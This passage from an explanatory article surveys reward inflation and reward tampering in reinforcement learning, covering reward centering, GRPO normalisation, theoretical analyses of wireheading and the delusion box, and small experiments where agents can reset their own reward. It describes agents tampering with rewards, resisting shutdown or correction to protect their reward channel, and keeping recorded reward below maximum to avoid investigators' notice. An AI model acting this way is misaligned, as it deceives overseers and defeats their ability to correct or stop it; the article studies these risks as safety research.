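The second column, simple compounding, suggests why the agent starts getting stuck on the easy goal so abruptly between 10% and 50% inflation. Suppose the agent finds the better goal early on, records a reward of 1, and rarely returns, while it keeps visiting the easy goal and recording its rising reward. At 50% inflation, the easy goal's reward exceeds that old record after about 340,000 steps. At 5%, this would take longer than the whole run. (The calculation leaves out discounting, which favours the nearer goal even more.) Longer exploration helps because the agent keeps returning to the better goal and updating its estimate. At any given moment, the better goal's reward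 is still four times as large, so the agent goes wrong only because it compares rewards from different times.

If reward inflation never stops, the value estimates cannot settle, because their targets keep growing. Once inflation stops and the old entries have left the replay buffer, all the stored rewards have the same multiplier, and the usual convergence guarantees for table-based Q-learning apply again.

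### Subtracting the average reward

In a task that never ends, a constant added to every reward leaves a large shared offset in the values, and the agent has to learn it separately for each state. *Reward centering* removes the offset by keeping a running average of the rewards and learning from each reward minus that average:

average ← average + β(r − average)

β sets how quickly the average reward changes. If every reward rises by 100, the average soon rises by 100 too, and the difference between each reward and the average returns to what it was before.

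Naik and colleagues tested the effect of shifting rewards on a queue of jobs with different priorities, where an agent decides which jobs to accept for a limited number of servers. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all the rewards. The best policy is the same in all five versions, but ordinary Q-learning learned at substantially different rates. With centering, the learning curves were similar. Centering also kept the learned values small. With a discount factor of 0.999, the typical value was about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it.

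The damage can be much worse in larger networks. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 MuJoCo tasks, including a version of HalfCheetah where good agents earn around 10 points a step. On that task, four common algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over random actions. On Humanoid, three of the four did worse than random. With reward centering, the shift changed HalfCheetah results by less than 5%.

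When an agent learns from old or exploratory behaviour, a simple running average of rewards measures what that behaviour earned, not what the policy being evaluated would earn. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the true average was 0.25 but the running average settled near 0.5. With gamma at 0.99, an error of 0.25 shifts every value by 25. Their alternative adjusts the average using the TD error. Wan and colleagues found it the most effective of three versions, though the simple average worked surprisingly well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) argues that the TD-error version can become unstable in deep networks, because an update rarely changes an estimate by exactly the amount the TD error implies. Using the actual change in the estimate instead improved performance on the Atari game Pong, although the ordinary version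 was also stable there.

Centering can do harm in tasks that end, where a constant shift in rewards can change the best policy. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step. Centering turns every reward into zero, so the agent has no reason to leave. In other tasks, changing the incentive is useful. *ProRL* (2026) describes a system that recommends a series of items and can raise its total reward just by making the series longer, because the average reward per item is positive. After that average is subtracted, an extra item raises the total only if it is better than average.

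Subtracting the average reward does not protect against a change of scale, because if all the rewards double, their average and every difference from it double too. *Reward normalisation* corrects for scale by dividing each reward by a running measure of how much rewards vary, usually their standard deviation. When Lee and colleagues tried this on MuJoCo without subtracting the average, it scored 64.1, slightly below the 68.6 of ordinary training.

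### Normalising within a group of answers

Language-model training often combines subtraction and division. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe as the workhorse of current reasoning training, the model answers the same prompt several times. A verifier gives each answer a reward, *R*. The training program then computes the answer's *advantage* from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards in that group:

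advantage = (R − μ)/σ

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Now multiply every reward in the group by a positive number *c* and add a constant *k*. The mean becomes cμ + k and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so

(cR + k − cμ − k)/(cσ) = (R − μ)/σ

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and would have the same advantages if every reward were a million times larger. The factor can differ between prompts or grow during training, as long as it is the same for every answer in a group. GRPO applies its KL penalty separately, so inflating the rewards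 does not weaken the penalty relative to the reward, as it does when training uses raw rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it cancels added constants, but multiplying the rewards multiplies its advantages by the same factor.

Many programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This makes little difference when rewards inflate, but if they deflate so much that their standard deviation is about the size of that number, the advantages shrink too.

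Normalisation cannot cancel inflation that affects only some of the answers. If the verifier raises the worst answer's reward from 0.2 to 100, that answer's advantage changes from −1.34 to 1.73. The other three end up between −0.57 and −0.58, so training pushes the model away from the best answer almost as hard as from the others. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage in a group of *G* answers can exceed √(*G* − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers. Raising the reward to a million would therefore add almost nothing to the inflated answer's advantage, but it would shrink the differences between the other answers' advantages further towards zero.

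A single verifier error can also have a large effect. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers and the verifier passes one of them. With rewards of 1 and 0, the passed answer gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. If the verifier had rejected all eight, every reward would have been zero and the group would have produced no update from the rewards.

There is also no learning signal when every answer gets full marks, a case that *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines. A verifier that passes everything inflates the rewards of wrong answers to match those of right ones, and rescaling cannot recover the difference. Even with accurate marking, all the answers in a group often get the same reward. Bay and Yearick calculate from measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong.

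Dividing by the standard deviation can also inflate small differences in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a recommender whose reward is the share of 40 people who named the recommended item. If one recommendation in a group matches an item that one person named, and the rest match nothing, the standard deviation is tiny. After division, the matching recommendation gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 people had named that item.

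## Whether an agent would choose to raise its own reward

In the experiments so far, the training program set the size of the rewards and the agents could not change it. Yampolskiy's prediction is about a system that can. The argument that such a system would raise its own reward needs four premises:

- **Access.** The agent can alter the reward it records.
- **Foresight.** It predicts what the alteration will do.
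- **Ranking.** It chooses between plans by the reward that each will record.
- **Cost.** After any effort and risk, altering the record brings in more reward than doing the task.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows, because tampering is then the plan with the highest recorded reward.

Whether an agent can change its own reward depends on how it is engineered. Lenat stopped Eurisko's cheating by moving some code out of its reach, and Yampolskiy expects hidden or hardwired reward functions to work for any system below human ability. He doubts that they would hold against a much more capable system, which could break the protection or get someone else to break it. Most theorists therefore assume that the agent can change its reward and ask whether it would.

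How much reward inflation harms goal achievement depends on how the agent alters its reward. Suppose a cleaning robot can spend its first hour raising its reward from 1 point per room to 10. If it cleans one room an hour and its discount factor (gamma) is 0.9 per hour, editing and then cleaning three rooms returns 9 + 8.1 + 7.29, or 24.39, compared with 2.71 for cleaning the three rooms immediately. The robot should inflate its reward, but it should still clean the house, an hour late, because it is rewarded for each room. It would gain from staying idle only if it could record reward without cleaning.

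### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that can raise its own reward. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent with infinite computing power that acts rationally in a partly unknown world (Heinisch, *Universal agents and utility functions*). Everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to always report the maximum reward of 1.

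Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and let *r̄* be the reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes that honest work would earn full marks in a world without a box. The two are equal when

P = 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. If honest work already earns the maximum reward, using the box can't increase it.

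Ring and Orseau build the ranking premise into the reward-seeking agent, whose utility at each step is the reward it receives, so this result doesn't test the premise. The problem doesn't depend on reward, as their other agents show. An agent whose goal is to see a certain observation uses the box to produce it. An agent scored on its predictions makes the box output something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, since the output of its own program teaches it nothing about the outside world. The other three can all satisfy their goals by controlling what they observe.

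### What the reward is about

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can show an agent, however clever, whether reward is a message about something else, such as a clean house. A designer might hope the agent would understand it that way, but if people send a high reward when they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

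In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens.

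The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.6 per step and gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If that hypothesis is right, the card raises its reward by 0.4 on every step. If it is wrong, suppose the agent loses one step's reward. Over *N* steps, the expected gain is

0.1 × 0.4 × N − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.04N − 0.54

An agent gains from raising its own reward if it plans at least 14 steps ahead, and over 1,000 steps the gain is about 39 points. An agent that cares only about the next few steps has no reason to try, which is why Cohen and his co-authors consider short-sighted agents as a possible safeguard.

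*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up essay by Cohen, discusses the six assumptions behind the paper. Four of them concern whether the agent would try to tamper. It must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, and rationally weigh the benefits and drawbacks of learning. It must also have no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis, and be able to test that hypothesis without giving up much. The other two assumptions bear mainly on whether the agent would succeed. They are that an agent with enough options can probably achieve any feat that nobody can rule out in theory, and that an advanced agent would probably beat the people trying to stop it.

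Cohen accepts that some agents would break these assumptions. An agent that had only seen chessboards would probably favour "reward comes from winning at chess" over a complicated explanation involving a computer's memory, so it might never consider tampering. Cohen argues that agents doing useful work in the real world would already have a detailed model of that world, including the machinery that delivers their reward. Cohen estimates only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without attention to the problem would break at least one assumption, and calls that estimate optimistic. The estimate is a personal judgement. The step about bias is the least certain because it depends on how a particular system learns.

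### The chess machine's counter

In a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Steve Omohundro argues that an advanced agent would avoid tampering with its own reward. He imagines a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. The machine keeps a running count in memory and could increase that count directly. But first it uses its model of the world to predict how a version of itself that did this would behave. That version would spend its time adding to the counter and win fewer games, so the machine rejects the change.

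Suppose Omohundro's machine expects to win 60 of its next 100 games. If it tampers with its counter instead, the counter will read 1,000,000 but the machine will win no games. An agent that ranked outcomes by the counter would choose to tamper. Omohundro's machine has the access and foresight to do so easily, but it leaves the counter alone because it ranks outcomes by games won.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the two rankings side by side. For each action, a reward agent and a utility agent calculate

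reward agent: sum of P(state | action) × P(reward | state) × reward

utility agent: sum of P(state | action) × u(state)

where *u* gives the value of a state of the world. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent wins 80% of its games. Playing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to either agent. Rigging the reward sensor and losing the game is worth 1 to the reward agent and −1 to the utility agent. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. The reward agent would plug itself in and the utility agent would refuse.

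Writing *u* is difficult because a goal such as making people happy is much harder to define than a chess win. The function must also work with the agent's own representation of the world, which the designer may be unable to interpret if the agent is a neural network. Bill Hibbard, who proposed utility functions based on the agent's model of the world, accepts that they have no simple mathematical expression. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that they need an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about gross errors, but an agent that avoids them could still have the wrong definition of a happy person.

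### Judging a change of goal

The chess machine compared two futures by its current standard. An agent that can rewrite its utility function could instead judge each future by the standard it would have in that future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much this choice matters. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the maximum score.

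Suppose an agent normally earns a reward of 0.6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step has a return of 10, so continuing to play normally is worth 6. After raising its own reward, the agent would have no reason to play well. Suppose it would then earn only 0.1 per step by the original reward function, for a return of 1. The paper defines three kinds of agent, which would value this edit differently.

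| Agent | How it judges the future | Playing on | Making the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever function it will have then | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | By its present function, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing the change in behaviour | 6 | 1 | Plays on |

The function "return 1" is provably always an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent, because no other function can give a higher total. The ignorant agent has no reason either to edit itself or to avoid doing so, so it might wreck its goals by accident. The realistic agent may change its code, for example to run faster, but only in ways that leave its actions equally good by its original standard.

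An agent that foresees the effects of raising its own reward will still make the edit if it judges those effects by the standard it will have afterwards. Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says it is a misunderstanding to expect an agent to judge by "whatever utility function it may have in the future". He is right about the agent he describes, but the 2016 paper warns that agents built to maximise reward at each time step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, do have a reason to make the edit.

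The realistic agent also has a drawback, because it will resist attempts to correct a mistake in its original function, for the same reason that it refuses to install "return 1".

### Current-reward-function optimisation

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. They use causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For an ordinary agent that can reach its reward function, two routes lead from an action to a later reward:

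action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the state of its environment. If the agent can also earn reward by changing its reward function, it may have a reason to tamper. *Current-reward-function optimisation* removes this second route by having the agent score every imagined future with the reward function it has when it decides. That function already exists when the agent acts, so no action can change it. In symbols, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function in force at time *t* and *k* is the time of the decision.

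This answers the case in Yampolskiy's passage. If a clean room is worth 1 point today, a plan to raise the reward to 1,000,000 points tomorrow still scores 1 point for each room cleaned, and the agent wastes the time it spends editing the reward.

One indirect route remains:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward

Changing the reward function would change what the agent does afterwards, and therefore the world. The paper illustrates this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object.

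An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. A current-reward-function agent that considers how changing its reward function would affect its later decisions avoids the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. Another version plans as if its present self would make all its future decisions, so it sees no benefit in changing or protecting its reward function. It lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds, but it also won't guard its reward function against accidents.

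These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also don't rule out tampering with the function's inputs. The paper describes a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and can appear to have arrived without moving. The car's current reward function would give that outcome full reward, because it receives only the reported position. The 2016 results have the same gap, since the chess agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard program.

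Several proposals try to close this loophole. Dewey argues that evidence of tampering will appear in the agent's history, so a well-designed utility function would discount the reports that follow. Hibbard proposes rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. A car that had exploited the GPS bug would still believe it was in the garage. The 2021 paper finds that this works if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly and if observations sometimes reveal how the task is going.

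Everitt and Hutter's method lets the agent learn its utility function from the rewards it receives, but forbids any action for which the agent's reward prediction differs from the one implied by its beliefs about utility. Suppose a chess-playing agent can receive rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and does not yet know which positions are good. Its beliefs about utility then imply a one-third probability of a reward of 1. If it rigged its reward sensor to read 1, it would predict that reward with certainty. The two predictions disagree, so the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor. Without this rule, it would behave exactly like an ordinary reward-maximizing agent. Researchers do not yet know how to set up the agent's initial beliefs reliably.

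Cohen's essay argues that an agent using current-reward-function optimisation would still build helpers to feed it whichever observations score highest, and that the 2021 paper's solution to false inputs works only when the designer can supply a perfect model of the world. The 2021 paper requires less than that. In its grid example, the agent can learn to tell a diamond from a picture of a diamond taped to its camera, because it can clear the pictures away and look again. But nobody has shown that an agent learning about the real world would always keep the diamond itself as its goal.

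### One error in a hundred

Yampolskiy has a different reply to Omohundro and Dewey, whose agents refuse harmful edits because they predict the consequences correctly. He argues that nobody can predict everything in a chaotic world. If an agent judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, one decision in 100 will be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, so Yampolskiy concludes that it would "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

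If an agent errs on 1% of its decisions and the errors are independent, its chance of making *n* decisions without an error is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% for 100 decisions and about 1% for 459. To have a 99% chance of making a million decisions without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

The calculation is right, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. The trillions of decisions include every kind, while the 1% error rate applies only to decisions about changing the reward function. An agent that considered one such change a year would go 100 years between errors on average. Some of those errors would also be rejections of good changes, which don't make the agent unsafe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, makes a change only after proving that it is useful by the present standard, so it usually makes no change when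 it is uncertain.

Errors may not be independent either. If they all come from one flaw that the agent has a 1% chance of having, there is a 99% chance that it never makes an error, however many decisions it makes. Repeating a decision adds risk only if something about it is new each time.

Searching through many possible edits makes an agent more likely to adopt a harmful one. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 harmful edits and is 99% accurate, correctly rejecting 990 but mistakenly rating the other 10 as excellent. If it then adopts the edit with the highest rating, it is likely to pick one of those 10, so a single search can be enough to cause harm.

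Even if Yampolskiy is right about the errors, they would not necessarily inflate the reward. A mistaken edit could raise a value, lower it or scramble the whole function. The argument therefore supports his claim that behaviour would become unpredictable better than his claim that the program would spend all its time increasing its reward. He suggests another reason for the second claim, which is that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall aim was to fulfil goals in general, and switch to an easier one. That describes the hedonistic agent, but the realistic agent has no such general aim, because it judges an easier goal by how well it would serve the present one.

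### Whether training produces an agent that seeks reward

All the agents above have an explicit formula for ranking plans. Most modern systems are neural networks with no such formula, so their designers cannot look up what they are trying to achieve. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that they must be pursuing reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if, when it can either get reward or complete the task but not both, it reliably chooses the reward.

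A 2023 note limits the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. In their simplest form, after each action, the training program computes

change in weights = learning rate × return × gradient of log π(action)

The gradient points in the direction that would make the action more probable, and the return determines how far to move. Reward therefore shapes the network by strengthening whatever led to the action, and the network doesn't need to represent reward at all. A robot could learn to clean in response to dirt, just as a person can have a habit without thinking about how they acquired it.

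This kind of training also cannot strengthen an action that the agent never takes. If an agent has a one-in-10-million chance of tampering in each episode, it has only about a 10% chance of trying it once in a million episodes. But if it does try, tampering can become a habit without any foresight by the agent. With raw rewards, a tampered score of 1,000,000 would change the weights a million times as much as a normal score of 1. GRPO limits the change from any single answer, though repeated tampering could still become a habit.

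Cohen's essay replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. Having learned this strategy, it could apply it elsewhere, including to the machinery that delivers its reward. The argument that such tasks require pursuing reward is convincing. It is less certain that the agent would apply the strategy to its reward machinery, because it could learn to work out the rules of a new game without extending the habit to the computer it runs on.

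The two sides also disagree about what human behaviour shows. Few people organise their lives around stimulating their own reward system, which seems to support Turner. Cohen answers that people are born with many drives they didn't learn from reward, so they are poor evidence about a system trained only on reward.

The objection also applies only to some systems. The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. A program that searches ahead and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward meets the ranking premise by design.

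For policy-gradient training, Turner is right that high reward during training doesn't show that a system seeks reward. If pizza and reward always arrive together, an agent that wants pizza and one that wants reward get the same score, so training doesn't favour either. Their scores differ when the reward is wrong. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a certain kind of bad answer, and the chance to exploit this arises in 2% of tasks. An agent that aims for the recorded reward can collect those points, while an agent that cares only about the task will miss them. Inflated rewards therefore make training favour reward-seeking agents slightly but steadily. Experiments on current AI agents have begun to measure whether this effect is strong enough to matter.

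### Rewards with and without a ceiling

If an agent ranks plans by recorded reward and can set that reward directly, what it does next depends on whether the reward has a maximum.

If the maximum is 1 and the agent already receives 1 at every step, a higher number is impossible. It can improve its return only by making the reward last. If it has a probability *p* of being shut down after each step, its expected return is

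1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If an agent has fixed its reward at the maximum of 1 per step, gamma is 0.99, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, its expected discounted total is about 50. Cutting the chance of shutdown to 0.1% raises the total to 91, and removing it gives 100. The agent can now increase its total only by protecting itself. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simple case, the optimal reward agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. In that case, the agent can rig its reward and still observe the outside world, and its reward falls to zero if something replaces its code.

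This is the basis for the fear, which Yampolskiy attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a machine might kill people to protect its reward channel. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly warns that a generalist agent could best maximise its reward by seizing the reward mechanism and entrenching its position. The danger depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the discount factor, gamma, is zero, the agent gives future reward no weight and so has no reason to avoid being shut down after the present step. The 2016 self-modification paper also allows for milder outcomes, in which an agent that has given itself maximum reward is indifferent to being turned off.

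Without a maximum, the agent can always do better by making the number larger. Suppose the cleaning robot never runs out of dirty rooms and can spend a step adding a zero to its pay per room. If it adds *k* zeros and then cleans for ever, with gamma at 0.9, its return is

0.9ᵏ × 10ᵏ × 10 = 9ᵏ × 10

Cleaning at once returns 10, adding one zero to the reward first returns 90, and adding two returns 810. One more zero is always better, so there is no best plan. A robot that always chose to add another zero would never clean a room and so would receive no reward. It would do exactly what Yampolskiy predicted, devoting all its time to modifying its reward, but it would fail even by its own standard. If the reward were capped at 1,000,000 points a room, the robot would add six zeros and then clean forever.

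If the robot can write its total score directly, it doesn't need to clean in either case. Yampolskiy describes a machine that turns all the matter in the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number. This requires a reward with no ceiling. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers stops at about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so the agent would also have to change how it stores the number and count the result as more reward. Ring and Orseau's agents could not do this because their rewards stop at 1 by definition.

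A ceiling on reward can also remove the motive to tamper. The 2021 paper points out that an agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives every state the maximum, although such a function is useless for training.

### When an agent would lower a reward

An agent that ranks plans by recorded reward usually has no reason to lower a reward. It would do so only if it got something in return worth more than the points it gave up. Removing a 5-point penalty counts as an increase, because the recorded value rises from −5 to 0.

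An agent that can set its own reward might keep it below the maximum to avoid attention. Suppose the maximum is 1, and people investigate any agent that records it, with a 10% chance per step of shutting it down. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, recording 1 at every step has an expected return of about 9. If recording 0.8 attracts no attention, its return is 80, so the agent should record 0.8 instead. That may still be far more than its work merits, in which case the reward is still inflated but the inflation is harder to notice.

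An agent might also lower a reward to control its own later choices. Suppose it discounts at 0.99 but expects a later version of itself to discount at 0.9. As in the earlier example with these discounts, the later version will take 5 points immediately rather than wait four steps for 7, although the present agent would prefer to wait. The present agent can make the later version wait by cutting the early reward from 5 to 4. The present agent loses nothing by its own standard, since it never intended to take the early reward.

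Third, the 2021 paper notes that if other agents can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A trading program might cut the reward it gives itself for breaking a deal, so that partners who can read its code will trust it and agree to deals they would otherwise refuse.

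## Experiments in which agents can change their own reward

Researchers can test whether a trained neural network would raise its own reward by giving it the means to do so. They need to record how often the agent tampers with its reward and whether it still does its task, because an agent could inflate its reward and keep working.

### An agent with three needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested small agents with a *homeostatic* reward, which works like hunger. The agent has internal needs that grow over time. It earns reward when something relieves them and loses reward as they grow back. In this case there are three needs: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each need, *h*, lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The agent's overall discomfort, called its drive, is

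D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the reward for each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Over an episode of *T* steps these rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T

The terms in between cancel, much as they do for potential-based bonuses. The drive starts at 0.75 and cannot fall below zero, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 points per episode from its needs. Metoyer proves that the cap also holds with discounting. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this as a safer target, because they give an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

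The agents also earned a task reward of up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions. In a grid puzzle called DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In another, KeyCorridor, they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. One of their seven actions normally does nothing, but in the tampering runs it reset all three needs to zero.

Pressing this button at the start of an episode earns the full 0.75 points. Later presses only restore the points the agent has lost since the previous press. If each need grows by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves it, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. By then the agent has lost 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 points, which another press restores.

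Metoyer trained 20 agents in each condition with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Some versions normalised the advantages in each batch, much as GRPO does within a group of answers. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
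|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey conditions, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In a control with normalisation and only the task reward, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. At the slower growth rate, the homeostatic reward therefore helped when agents could not reset it, but was worse than no extra reward when they could.

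### Why the agents failed

An agent that neglected the task for the button was following a suboptimal policy. An agent can earn at most 0.75 points in an episode without solving the puzzle. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that, at the settings with a button, a good solution always earned at least 1.46 in discounted return. The best plan found was to press the button once or twice and then solve the puzzle. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7.

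The button adds very little to the return of a good plan. In a simplified version of DoorKey, it added 0.012 points at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. It adds to the return only because the homeostatic reward is not quite a potential-based bonus. If the designer multiplied the drive after each step by gamma and treated the final drive as zero, the needs would contribute 0.75 points to every episode, whatever the agent did.

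The agents did not press the button obsessively either. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14% of steps. The trained DoorKey agents pressed it on about 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when they grew quickly. Their other choices also stayed close to random. They collected the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in at most 17%, and most episodes ran almost to the limit of 640 steps.

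Metoyer calls the result wireheading, but also describes it more carefully as PPO failing to learn the task and keeping a diffuse policy. The second description fits the evidence better. PPO may have failed because even a nearly random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low and collect almost all of the 0.75 points. Frequent small rewards for relief may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation. They also used only one setting for PPO's bonus for varied actions, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are almost as varied as possible.

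Penalising button presses got the agents to solve the task again. With normalisation and slow-growing needs, a penalty of 0.01 points per press raised the number of solved runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 or 1 raised it to all 20. In the simplified puzzle, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalties that worked were well above what a press is worth to a good planner. The agents still learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 than without the button, averaging 60% success over the whole of training, compared with 90%.

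### Predictions that failed

Before each of the four main rounds of experiments, Metoyer wrote down predictions. These covered 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected 3 of 20 runs to solve the task, but all 20 did. Another failed hypothesis was that agents would partly learn the task and then unlearn it because of the button. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

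Several other failures concerned agents that had no button but relieved a need by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming. With normalisation, no DoorKey agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. A formula based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward did not predict farming. Larger rewards did not produce more farming when normalisation was off, because no agent farmed the homeostatic reward in that condition. Starting agents near the goal did not reduce farming either, and persistent farming did not carry over to KeyCorridor.

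Three more predictions failed. Needs that grew back did not speed up learning. Normalisation did not increase the number of agents that pressed the button repeatedly, because every DoorKey agent with a button already did so. The ninth failure was partly due to measurement, because the rule for identifying farmers also counted agents in a control condition where they could earn each bonus only once.

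Farming was a poor way to earn reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, farmers ended each episode with between −1.5 and −1.3 points from their needs, because repeatedly picking up the key relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. But in a control where agents received a fixed, uncapped bonus for every pick-up, all 20 farmed the bonus even without normalisation. They picked up the key about 297 times an episode and earned about 77 bonus points, while finishing the task was worth at most 1.

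Bounding the reward therefore removed a strong incentive to abandon the task, but did not ensure that the agents learned it. This matters for safety arguments based on incentives, because they describe what the best policy would do, and PPO did not find that policy here. The evidence comes from two small puzzles and one main training configuration, so designers can't use it to estimate how often the same failure would occur elsewhere.

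### A snake and a drug

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which an agent could choose an inflated reward but could not alter it. They adapted the game Snake, where a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" seed that earned *k* times the normal reward but made the snake grow by *u* squares instead of one. A longer snake is harder to steer, so the drug increases immediate reward but reduces later reward.

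Behzadan and colleagues call behaviour addictive if the agent prefers the drug even though it leads to a worse future. Suppose a normal seed earns *r*. The two choices are then worth

drug: k × r + γ × (future value after the drug)

seed: r + γ × (future value after the seed)

The drug is certain to win if its extra reward outweighs everything the snake could earn by avoiding it. On a board *n* squares wide, a snake of starting length L₀ can eat at most n² − L₀ normal seeds before it fills the board. This gives a sufficient condition for preferring the drug:

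(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

A second condition, k/u < 1, makes the drug worse than normal seeds in the long run, because it gives less reward for each square of growth.

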